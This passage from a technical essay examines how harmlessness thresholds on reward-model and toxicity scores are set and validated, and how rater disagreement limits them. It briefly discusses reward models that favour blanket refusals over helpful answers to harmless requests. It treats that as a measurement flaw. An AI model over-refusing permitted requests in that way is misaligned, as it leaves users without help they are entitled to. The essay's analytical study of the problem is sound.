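| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 |

At least 714 of the answers were safe, so the Safe RLHF cost model flagged at least 628 safe answers as harmful. One of these, a reply to a user who wanted to get into government databases, described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues blame this on the cost model reacting to alarming words.

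A zero point in the wrong place for these prompts would also let few answers pass, nearly all of them safe. Trying other thresholds would help to separate the two explanations. If a higher threshold let through the safe answers without many unsafe ones, the ranking was sound and only the zero point was wrong. The test also favoured the rival model, because its makers drew the prompts from their own dataset and trained the model on labels that followed their own rule. Under that rule, any information with a possible malicious use is unsafe, whatever the user intended.

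The rival model learns only from safe and unsafe labels, without comparisons. Dai and colleagues had already used a safety classifier's output as the cost during training, and it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. Both results can be right because the two groups tested different uses. A threshold needs an accurate boundary between safe and unsafe answers, while training also benefits from information about which of two harmful answers is worse.

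### Ratings from users

Ordered ratings of single answers offer another way to put different prompts on the same scale. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 answers from real chatbot conversations, without comparison pairs. A language model classified each user's reaction to an answer from their next message. A clear rejection got 1, a correction 2, positive engagement 3 and clear satisfaction 4. Most follow-up messages showed no clear reaction, and Peng and colleagues left out those that remained neutral after further checks.

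For each answer, WildReward estimates three probabilities: $p_1$ that the rating is above 1, $p_2$ that it is above 2 and $p_3$ that it is above 3. With $y$ as the actual rating, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3} \big[\mathbf{1}(y>k)\log p_k + \mathbf{1}(y \le k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The final score is

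$$R = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. The score estimates the rating itself, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would make the estimates wrong and increase the loss.

Peng and colleagues then tested whether a single threshold could work across prompts. They collected 948 answers that WildReward had not seen, each with a positive or negative user reaction, and calculated the AUC over the whole set. The AUC here measures how often a well-received answer to one prompt outscores a badly received answer to another. WildReward did clearly better than the conventional reward models they tested.

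The shift argument would predict this result, although WildReward had an advantage because the test labels came from almost the same procedure as its training labels. A common scale also doesn't show where the threshold should go. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than harm, and someone who asks for a methamphetamine recipe and gets one may well say thank you.

Peng and colleagues also report an average calibration error of only 2.8%, but they measured it on pairs of answers. They used the gap between two scores to predict how likely the model was to have chosen the better answer, then checked the prediction. The shift cancels out of that gap too, so the figure does not support a threshold on single answers.

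### Where a refusal lands

Even with a fixed zero, someone has to decide where refusals belong on the scale. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and their complaints would give the refusal a low rating. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of their data. They also trained a version of the smaller WildReward model without the corrections and tested both versions on pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark.

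| Correct choice | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Answer a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Correcting a few hundred labels turned a model that usually preferred answering harmful requests into one that usually preferred refusing them. The corrections also made the model worse at recognising when a refusal was unnecessary.

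*Safe RLHF-V*, which extends the cost model to questions about images, uses a scale from −3 to 3. Refusals without any guidance get 0 or 1, while answers that warn and advise the user get 2 or 3. The reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would therefore pass a threshold of 0 but fail a threshold of 2. Under the BeaverTails rule, the same reply is safe if it poses no risk. A reward model trained on general preferences could give it a low score just because people found it unhelpful.

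### A threshold of −3 in use

Pant's study shows how these problems combine in an ordinary evaluation. He tested versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, and scored their answers with a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. That reward model gives a single score for how much people would prefer an answer, but Pant used it to judge both harmlessness and helpfulness, with thresholds of −3 and −2 respectively.

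Under these definitions, an answer can't be both helpful and harmful, because every score above −2 is also above −3. The detailed methamphetamine recipe that Ji and colleagues describe as both could have only one of those labels. Pant partly avoids this problem by measuring harmlessness on one set of 50 prompts and helpfulness on another.

He reports that harmful answers in his samples consistently scored below −4, while benign or neutral ones scored between about −2 and 1. A threshold of −3 falls in the middle of the gap. But the gap is only 2 points wide, and it would close if scores shifted by that much from one prompt to another. The samples could rule this out only if they covered many kinds of prompt.

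His prompts cover few kinds of harm. He drew the harmful ones at random from a keyword search. That search could return a question about killing weeds, and it would miss most requests about fraud or drugs. Whatever the harmlessness rate measures, it applies mainly to conversations about violence.

The sampling error is also large. With 50 answers, the standard error of a rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}$$

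For a rate of 48% this is about 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction.

| Model | Harmless | 95% interval | Helpful | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42% | 28–56% | 22% | 11–33% |
| SFT | 48% | 34–62% | 56% | 42–70% |
| DPO | 36% | 23–49% | 46% | 32–60% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 30–58% | 66% | 53–79% |

The harmlessness intervals all overlap heavily. Because all four models answered the same prompts, a more exact test compares two models only on the prompts where one passed and the other failed. SFT passed 24 of the 50 prompts and DPO passed 18. If the two differed on only six prompts and SFT passed all six, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If they differed on eight, with SFT passing seven and DPO one, the figure would be 7%, above the usual limit of 5%. Two models whose totals differ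 by six probably disagree on more than six prompts, so the study is weak evidence that SFT was safer than DPO.

The helpfulness results are stronger. The untrained model passed 11 times and the model trained with SFT and then DPO passed 33 times, a far larger difference than sampling error would explain. Training raised the scores on ordinary requests, though this doesn't show what those scores measure.

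Pant writes in his abstract that SFT followed by DPO "outperforms all others across all metrics", but in his table SFT alone has a higher harmlessness rate (48%) than the combined method (44%). The combined method leads on helpfulness and on the average of the two rates. Pant also calls the untrained model the worst on both sets of average scores, but the combined model's average on the harmful prompts was 0.08 points lower. Both models answered the same prompts, so differences in prompts can't explain that gap, though it is small enough to be noise.

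Pant leaves human ratings for future work. He considers the reward model reliable partly because its training data included the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. He trained and tested his chatbots on the same dataset, so the reward model and the chatbots may share the dataset's mistakes. He also found many pairs in the dataset where he could hardly tell which answer was supposed to be less harmful.

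### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Llama 2's developers tested an OpenAssistant reward model this way. It was built on DeBERTa V3 Large, the same base network as Pant's scorer. It agreed with people on 68.4% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and 53.4% of Meta's safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Pant may have used a different version, but these figures give little support for his using the score to measure safety.

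Even much better accuracy figures would not validate a threshold. Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench benchmark gives a reward model a point whenever it scores the better answer above the worse one, so adding 3 to all the scores for one prompt can't change the result. A model could therefore get every pair right and still be useless with a threshold.

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly even if a single threshold on its scores would misclassify many of them. Suppose that each prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer, and the safe one always scores 2.5 points higher. The accuracy on pairs is then 100%. But if both scores also shift together from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best possible threshold would classify only about 66% of the answers correctly. This standard deviation is invented, and a developer would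 have to estimate the real one from human labels on answers to many prompts.

The safety part of RewardBench has 740 pairs. The better answer is a refusal in 490 of them, and a reply to a harmless question with alarming words in the other 250. Assuming the worse answer in those 250 pairs is a refusal, a model that always scored refusals higher would get 66% of the pairs right. It would also score "I can't help with that" above the correct warning about bleach.

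Dai and colleagues measured the Safe RLHF cost models' accuracy on pairs and their accuracy around zero in each of three rounds of training. The results show that the two can move in opposite directions.

| Round | Pairs ranked correctly | Answers on the correct side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

Between the first and second rounds, the cost model ranked pairs slightly better, but its errors about which side of zero an answer belonged on more than tripled. The answers also changed between rounds, and from the second round the team added prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. Still, someone who checked only the pairs would have thought the model was getting slightly better. In the first round, the model ranked a quarter of pairs wrongly but still put most answers on the correct side of zero, perhaps because many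 pairs contain two safe or two harmful answers that are hard to tell apart.

Recent benchmark results also support this. Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models trained on pairs. The top scorer on RewardBench got 95.1%, but 54.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model chooses the correct answer when style and length favour the wrong one. Another got 94.3% on RewardBench and 42.1% on the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. The larger WildReward model got 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight, and 69.7% on the hard pairs, above all of them. WildReward also did best in the test that compares scores across prompts, the only one of these tests that a shift in scores between prompts would affect.

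## How far do people agree about what is harmless?

The tests described so far compare a score with human labels, which assumes that the labels are right. Most datasets have three to five labels per text, and many keep only the majority verdict, which hides how many people disagreed. A few research groups have asked a hundred or more people about the same texts, and the minority was often large.

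### Inside DICES

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one set of 350 conversations, the researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. Each person rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

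In the smaller set, raters answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and the promotion of brands or celebrities. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their rating of the conversation was unsafe. This definition of safety is broader than harmlessness, because a chatbot can endorse a brand without hurting anyone. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

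Safety specialists who write guidelines for such work also labelled the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them, rating 30% unsafe that the crowd had rated safe and 4% safe that the crowd had rated unsafe. A threshold that perfectly reproduced the crowd's verdicts would therefore pass the 30% that only the specialists rated unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues compared demographic groups mainly by how well their members agreed with each other. Latine raters had the highest agreement by a statistic that corrects for chance, while White raters had the largest share of people choosing the most popular answer. Both results can hold because when nearly everyone in a group calls nearly everything safe, a large share choose the most popular answer, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

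### Who objects to what

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive they found 15 social media posts, then answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five contained harmless swearing, as in a complaint about mosquito bites. The other five were in African American English, a dialect that classifiers often mislabel as abusive.

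The table gives correlations between raters' attitudes and how offensive they found the posts. A positive number means raters who held the attitude more strongly tended to find the posts more offensive.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
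| Belief in one "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservative raters objected less to prejudice and more to swearing, and were neither stricter nor more lenient overall. Adding more of them to a panel would make its labels more lenient for prejudiced posts and stricter for posts with swearing, which raising or lowering a single threshold can't reproduce.

The results for African American English were weaker. No attitude was significantly linked to how offensive people found those five posts, and Black and white raters did not differ, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which combined the dialect with swearing. Conservative raters in that study found the dialect posts more offensive.

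Sap and colleagues also checked whose opinions the Perspective API matched. On anti-Black posts, its toxicity scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and they call this analysis a pilot.

More recent studies have found group differences in ratings of AI output too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small panels judging AI-generated images. Women flagged more images than men for every type of violation. South Asian, Latinx and Black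 raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other groups marked safe.

Even with such differences, a person's group can be a poor predictor of their opinion. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Women, conservatives, people with less education and people who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings on average. But all the raters' measured traits together, including their values and empathy, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Allowing the traits to interact raised this to 6.9%, while the content of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues note that choosing requests that ranged from innocent to terrible limited how much of the variation traits could explain.

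*GRASP* (2023), a method for comparing agreement within and between groups, also suggests that groups are far from uniform. For one dataset, it gives results for ten groups, each defined by one of two regions and either an age band or a gender. Agreement beyond chance within these groups was only 0.06 to 0.19. In all five groups from one region, members agreed less with each other than with outsiders.

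A developer who recruits a demographically balanced panel will still find that its members disagree about what is harmless. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that choosing a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while choosing one for each person improved it by 86%.

### Carelessness, instructions, context and values

How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes: raters' mistakes, ambiguous policies and differing values. Better training can reduce mistakes and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity, but neither settles whose values should count. The paper's method fits a simple model to each person's labels to approximate the rules that person follows, showing developers where two people's rules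 differ. The paper also acknowledges that ambiguity and values are hard to separate. Making a vague policy precise often means taking a side in the moral dispute that divided the raters.

To find careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The second sign is less reliable, because someone who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were safe would give the same labels as someone who clicked without reading. Asking people to rate a text again later gives better evidence, since a changed rating shows that at least one of the two answers was a slip or a passing view.

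In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much instructions matter by splitting 60 people into three groups of 20 and changing only the instructions between groups. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

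| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In the first group, the figures imply that two people would agree by chance about 67% of the time, so agreement of 73.9% is not much better than chance. The short definition didn't improve agreement. People who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as people giving their own opinion, which suggests that they fell back on their own opinions too. A brief definition like Jigsaw's may therefore do little to make raters apply the same standard.

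Detailed guidelines can raise agreement by clearing up misunderstandings, but also by hiding differences in values, because people can follow a rule they disagree with. The high agreement under detailed guidelines therefore doesn't show that the other groups were confused. Asking people for both their own view and the verdict the guidelines require would help separate misunderstandings from differences in values.

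Missing context can divide people who share the same values. Li and colleagues' raters disagreed about a request for the objects that appear most often in academic reports of self-harm. A rater who pictured a medical student asking might rate it less harmful than one who pictured a teenager in crisis. The raters saw only the request, so we can't tell from their ratings which of them disagreed about harm and which had just imagined different people. Researchers could find out by telling all the raters who sent the request and comparing the spread of ratings before and after.

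When a person's views stay consistent across texts, that is evidence that people's values differ. Sap and colleagues measured raters' beliefs separately from their ratings and found that the two were correlated. Li and colleagues tested whether a person's ratings could be predicted from that person's other ratings by giving the language model GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 requests and having it predict the same rater's scores for 50 more. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 when it was given the whole group's average scores for the example requests instead.

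This would not be possible if the ratings were purely random, so part of the disagreement is stable. That part need not all be about values, because some people may use higher numbers than others for the same degree of concern, and a model could learn that from the examples too.

### Five raters, three rules

Most datasets turn several people's opinions into one label, and the rule for doing so can matter more than the opinions. Suppose a developer picks five raters at random, and each has a probability $q$ of calling a text unsafe. The probability that a majority does so is

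$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

and the probability that at least one does so is $1-(1-q)^5$.

| Each rater's chance of saying "unsafe" | At least one of five | Majority | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |

If five randomly chosen people rate each of 1,000 texts, and 20% of people would call each text unsafe, a majority rule will label about 58 of the texts unsafe. A rule that requires only one objection will label about 672. A classifier that flags exactly the texts labelled unsafe by the majority rule has perfect precision and recall under that rule. Its recall under the one-objection rule is 9%, even though the classifier and the ratings are the same.

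Three or more panel members objected to 58 of the 1,000 texts, but only by chance, since the same share of people objects to every text. A second panel would flag a different set of about 58, so a developer who adjusted a threshold to match the first panel's labels would be fitting it to random variation.

Another problem with the one-objection rule is that it becomes stricter as the panel grows. With 104 raters, as in DICES, a text that only 2% of people consider unsafe would fail 88% of the time. A majority vote avoids this problem, since a larger panel makes it more likely to match the majority of the population. But under a majority vote, objections from 40% of people have no more effect than objections from 4%, even if the 40% are the people the text insults. Jury learning, a later method, makes explicit whose votes count.

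A similar rule can apply to each rater's answers, as in DICES, where one "yes" is enough for an unsafe rating, and BeaverTails, where any one of 14 categories is enough. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to a random 2% of questions would rate about 28% of safe conversations unsafe if each conversation had 16 questions.

The rule for combining ratings affects trained models as well as tests. Ali and colleagues trained language models on their ratings and found that keeping the disagreement between raters reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Five-point ratings reduced it about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings.

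### The ceiling on a yes or no

If 70% of people call a text unsafe, the verdict "unsafe" matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time and "safe" matches 30% of the time. No fixed verdict can do better than 70%. For a set of $n$ texts, where $p_i$ is the share of people who call text $i$ unsafe, the highest possible agreement with a random person is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

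Suppose that people agree 95% to 5% on 80 of 100 texts and split 60% to 40% on the rest. A classifier that gives one verdict per text can then match at most 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%, of individual opinions. If it matched every majority verdict, it would score 100% in a test against those verdicts and still contradict 12% of individual opinions. The maximum can be much lower on particular texts. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of its participants agreed with Perspective when it rated content 90% likely to be toxic. Either deleting such content or leaving it up would contradict about half of the people asked.

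This limit applies only to the threshold. A score of 0.7 could exactly represent a split in which 70% of people judge a response unsafe and 30% disagree, but a threshold that turns the score into "unsafe" hides that disagreement.

Some raters contradict the majority by mistake, though, and a classifier shouldn't be penalized for not matching these mistakes. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to remove them before evaluating a classifier. It defines a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they rated the same text many times without remembering their earlier answers. The aim is to compare the classifier with each person's primary label, without merging the labels into one.

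The first step is to estimate $f$, the chance that a person gives something other than their primary label. If they rate a text twice, the two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, so the rate of differing answers is

$$r = 2f(1-f), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Jigsaw's public dataset of 1.8 million comments includes about 100,000 repeat ratings. Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by how much raters disagreed, because people change their answers more often on contested comments. In the group where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", repeat answers differed 29.1% of the time, so $f$ is about 0.18.

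The second step corrects the observed share of "toxic" labels, $s$:

$$s^* = \frac{s-f}{1-2f}$$

with negative results set to zero. If six of ten people called a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%. Removing the slips makes people look slightly more united, but a third of them still disagree. The last step draws ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and tests the classifier against all of them.

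Gordon and colleagues applied this to a popular type of classifier from Jigsaw's public competition and to a hypothetical one that always gives the majority verdict.

| Classifier and standard | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, against majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real, against individuals' primary labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Perfect majority predictor, against individuals' primary labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

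The real classifier's recall falls from 83% to 50%. A perfect predictor of the majority verdict would do no better, with a recall of 49.4%, because about half of all settled "toxic" opinions concern comments that most raters considered fine. Taking a majority vote removes those opinions from the dataset.

Gordon and colleagues present the last row as the best that any classifier could achieve. For the AUC, this is true only of classifiers that give a yes or no. A score based on the share of people who object could have an AUC above 0.734, because it would rank a comment that 45% of people object to above one that 2% object to, while the majority verdict treats both as fine. Changing the threshold could also trade precision against recall, and the real classifier's recall is already slightly above the "best" figure.

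The size of the correction depends on how much disagreement is treated as noise. The perfect predictor has an AUC of 0.697 if no disagreement is removed, and 0.806 under a second method, which estimates raters' slips from patterns among similar raters. In a check on 2,662 cases where someone had rated the same comment at least three times, the deconvolution moved measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the accuracy calculated from each person's most frequent answer. It also can't detect when someone misreads the instructions in the same way every time, because their repeat answers agree.

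Even with these uncertainties, toxicity is clearly different from tasks with a right answer. The perfect majority predictor matched individuals 99.7% of the time on which meaning of a word a sentence used, 91.1% on what an everyday picture showed, and 62.6% on the credibility of news articles.

### A written policy in place of a vote

One reply is that harmlessness should be judged against a developer's written policy on what counts as harmful, not against public opinion. The developer should train people to apply the policy and test the threshold against their labels. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive labelling, in contrast to descriptive labelling, which surveys what people think. They don't consider either better in general, but a company that has to enforce its own rules needs labels that follow them.

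The case for a policy is strongest where harm depends on facts. If most raters don't know that mixing bleach and ammonia gives off a poisonous gas, a majority will pass a reply that recommends mixing them, even though it is dangerous. But a text is offensive only if somebody takes offence, and specialists have no special knowledge of how other people feel. The 30% of DICES conversations that only the specialists called unsafe could include both dangers that the crowd overlooked and breaches of company rules that the crowd didn't care about.

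When raters follow a policy, disagreement is an error that someone should investigate, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need rewriting. A single yes-or-no verdict on each item can also match more of the raters' judgements. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, raters who went by their personal feelings agreed 73.9% of the time, which implies that such verdicts could match at most about 74% to 85% of their judgements. The limit is 85% if every tweet divided people to the same degree, and 74% if some tweets split them evenly and the rest produced no disagreement. With detailed guidelines, the same calculation gives 94% to 97%. A threshold could therefore come much closer to replacing these raters, but it would replace their reading of the guidelines rather than their personal feelings.

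The claim a developer can make also becomes narrower. "Harmless" now means that an answer complies with a particular policy, and readers need that policy to judge the result. A published policy has an advantage over a majority vote because people can read the rules and challenge them. But writing the rules still requires choosing one set of values, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice can ignore minorities who have no part in it. Even a long policy, such as the 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021, leaves some gaps.

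Expertise and shared instructions don't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 of language models' answers about mental health on eight criteria. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that the paper gives as the usual minimum. Some psychiatrists also consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained their ratings with a coherent but different approach to treatment.

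Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, but their low agreement is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that experts will supply the right answer. The difference in tasks may partly explain why untrained people in Röttger and colleagues' experiment agreed more, with a kappa of 0.78. Those people decided whether a tweet met written criteria, while the psychiatrists graded the quality of advice, which left more to their own judgement. Before choosing a threshold to match expert labels, a developer can have several experts independently label the same few hundred answers. If they agree as little as the psychiatrists did, a threshold that matches one expert will often contradict another.

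## How is a threshold chosen?

After deciding whose labels count, a developer still has to choose a threshold. Some use 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale, as *RealToxicityPrompts* did. Others read through examples, choose the threshold with the best F1, or find one that reaches the precision they want. Each method implies how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if the developer hasn't thought about it.

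### The cost of each error

Suppose a text has a probability $p$ of being unsafe. Flagging it is a mistake if the text is safe, so flagging costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average, where $c_{FN}$ is the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is at least as cheap as passing when $p\,c_{FN} \ge (1-p)\,c_{FP}$, which rearranges to

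$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so a developer doesn't need to put a monetary value on either error.

The rule can also be used in reverse, since a threshold of $t$ makes sense if a false alarm is $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as a miss. Coral's threshold of 0.8 for comments would mean that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. That might suit a website where a miss lets through one more rude comment, but it would be hard to defend for a chatbot that answers questions about bleach, where a miss could lead to injury.

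Correct flags often cost something too. Suppose a moderator reads every flagged text, always judges it correctly, and spends the same time on each one. Each flag then costs one review, $c_R$, whether the text is safe or not, and the threshold becomes $c_R/c_{FN}$. If a review costs 50 cents and a miss does $25 of damage, the moderator should read any text with at least a 2% chance of being unsafe, so a very low threshold can make sense for a first pass.

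### One score, several probabilities

The cost rule requires the probability that a text is unsafe in the stream where the developer will use the threshold. Perspective's scores don't give that directly because Jigsaw scaled them on a set of texts of which half were toxic. Among texts in such a set that score 0.9, nine are toxic for every one that isn't. In a stream where 1% of texts are toxic, there are 99 non-toxic texts for every toxic one, so among texts that score 0.9, nine are toxic for every 99 that aren't, which is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

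For a score $s$ calibrated on a half-toxic set and a prevalence $\pi$, the probability is

$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

| Score from a half-toxic set | Probability if 10% of texts are toxic | Probability if 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

A developer who considers both errors equally bad should therefore flag at 0.9 in the first stream and at 0.99 in the second. Using 0.5 in the second stream means flagging texts with a 1% chance of being toxic, which makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Even a developer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should flag only at scores of about 0.92 or higher there.

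The formula can correct for toxic texts being rarer in the new stream, but the conversion is right only if those texts score like the toxic texts in the old stream, and the same goes for non-toxic texts. Chatbot requests clearly fail this condition, since Perspective gave nearly all the toxic requests in ToxicChat a score below 0.7.

### Llama 2's 0.15

In Llama 2's training, a threshold of 0.15 determined when safety was rewarded rather than helpfulness. It had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. Calculating the number of errors also requires the share of answers that were unsafe. The first column below assumes 10%, and the second assumes 1% with the same recall and false-positive rate.

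| Per 1,000 answers | 10% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 100 | 10 |
| Hits | 55 | 5.5 |
| Misses | 45 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Precision | 89% | 42% |

At a precision of 0.89, 55 hits mean that about 62 answers were flagged, of which about 7 were safe. With 900 safe answers in total, the false-positive rate is about 0.76%. If 990 answers are safe instead, the same rate produces slightly more false alarms but there are only a tenth as many hits, so most flags are wrong.

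The 10% figure is an assumption and may be too low. In the developers' safety comparisons, about 44% of answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, a precision of 0.89 would mean a false-positive rate of 5.3%, and precision at 1% prevalence would fall to about 9%. A developer can't use a published precision to predict how a threshold will perform elsewhere without also knowing the prevalence.

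As training makes unsafe answers less common, a growing share of the answers that score below 0.15 will be safe. These false alarms seem fairly harmless, since the model just gets a safety reward for a safe answer. A miss is worse because it can lead to the model being rewarded for an unsafe answer, so the developers could have set the threshold higher to catch more of them. But the threshold applied only to prompts they hadn't tagged as risky. They reported the precision and recall of the threshold they chose, but not how much harm they expected from each kind of error, which they would need to justify the choice.

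### Reading through examples

Looking at samples, as Pant did to choose −3 and −2, is quick and will reveal a badly wrong threshold, but it is much worse at finding rare errors. If 10% of the answers that passed were unsafe, someone who read 30 of them would still have about a 4% chance of finding none unsafe. To rule out a rate of 1% with similar confidence, they would need to read about 300 answers and find none unsafe.

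The developer should mostly read texts that score near the candidate thresholds, because almost any threshold would correctly classify an obvious insult that scores 0.98 and a recipe that scores 0.01. Hiding the scores until the developer has judged each text also helps, because someone who knows that a text scored 0.8 may look for something wrong with it.

### 225 answers, three best thresholds

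With enough labels, a developer can try every threshold and keep the best. A small study shows how much the result depends on what "best" means. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants that see through a user's camera understand why a request is harmful. A model judge gave each answer up to five points: one for naming who could be hurt, two for how, and two for the consequence. The score measures understanding rather than harmlessness, but choosing a threshold for it raises the same problem.

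They collected 225 answers from five models and had three people judge each one. By majority vote, 149 showed understanding and 76 did not. They tried each threshold from 1 to 5 and chose the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the answers judged to show understanding and its accuracy on the rest. The counts above and the agreement and F1 figures below follow from their published rates.

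| Threshold | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Agreement | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 88.9% | 0.922 | 83.9% |
| 2 | 15 | 7 | **90.2%** | **0.928** | 87.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 89.3% | 0.917 | **89.4%** |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 87.1% | 0.895 | 89.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 84.4% | 0.870 | 87.3% |

Balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 3, while raw agreement and F1 are highest at 2. If wrongly crediting a model with understanding counts three times as much as the opposite error, the weighted error total is lowest at 4. F1 also depends on which answers count as positive, and is highest at 3 when those are the answers that lack understanding.

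The differences are also small given how few answers there are. The 95% interval for balanced accuracy runs from 83.3% to 94.4% at a threshold of 3 and from 83.8% to 93.5% at 4, so the data don't show which is better. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a threshold of 3 gives an overall rate of understanding of 62.7%, which is closer to the 66.2% found by human vote than the 56.9% at a threshold of 4. But a threshold of 2 gives 69.8%, which is about as close, so it is just as good a choice for someone who wants only the overall rate.

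Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe texts equal total weight, however rare either group is. If 10 of 1,000 texts are unsafe, missing one of them lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 false alarms do. A developer who maximises balanced accuracy on these texts is in effect treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The view of costs hidden in F1 is stranger. F1 can also be written as

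$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{\text{flagged texts} + \text{unsafe texts}}$$

Flagging one more text that has probability $p$ of being unsafe adds, on average, $2p$ to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. With calibrated probabilities and a large set of texts, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1.

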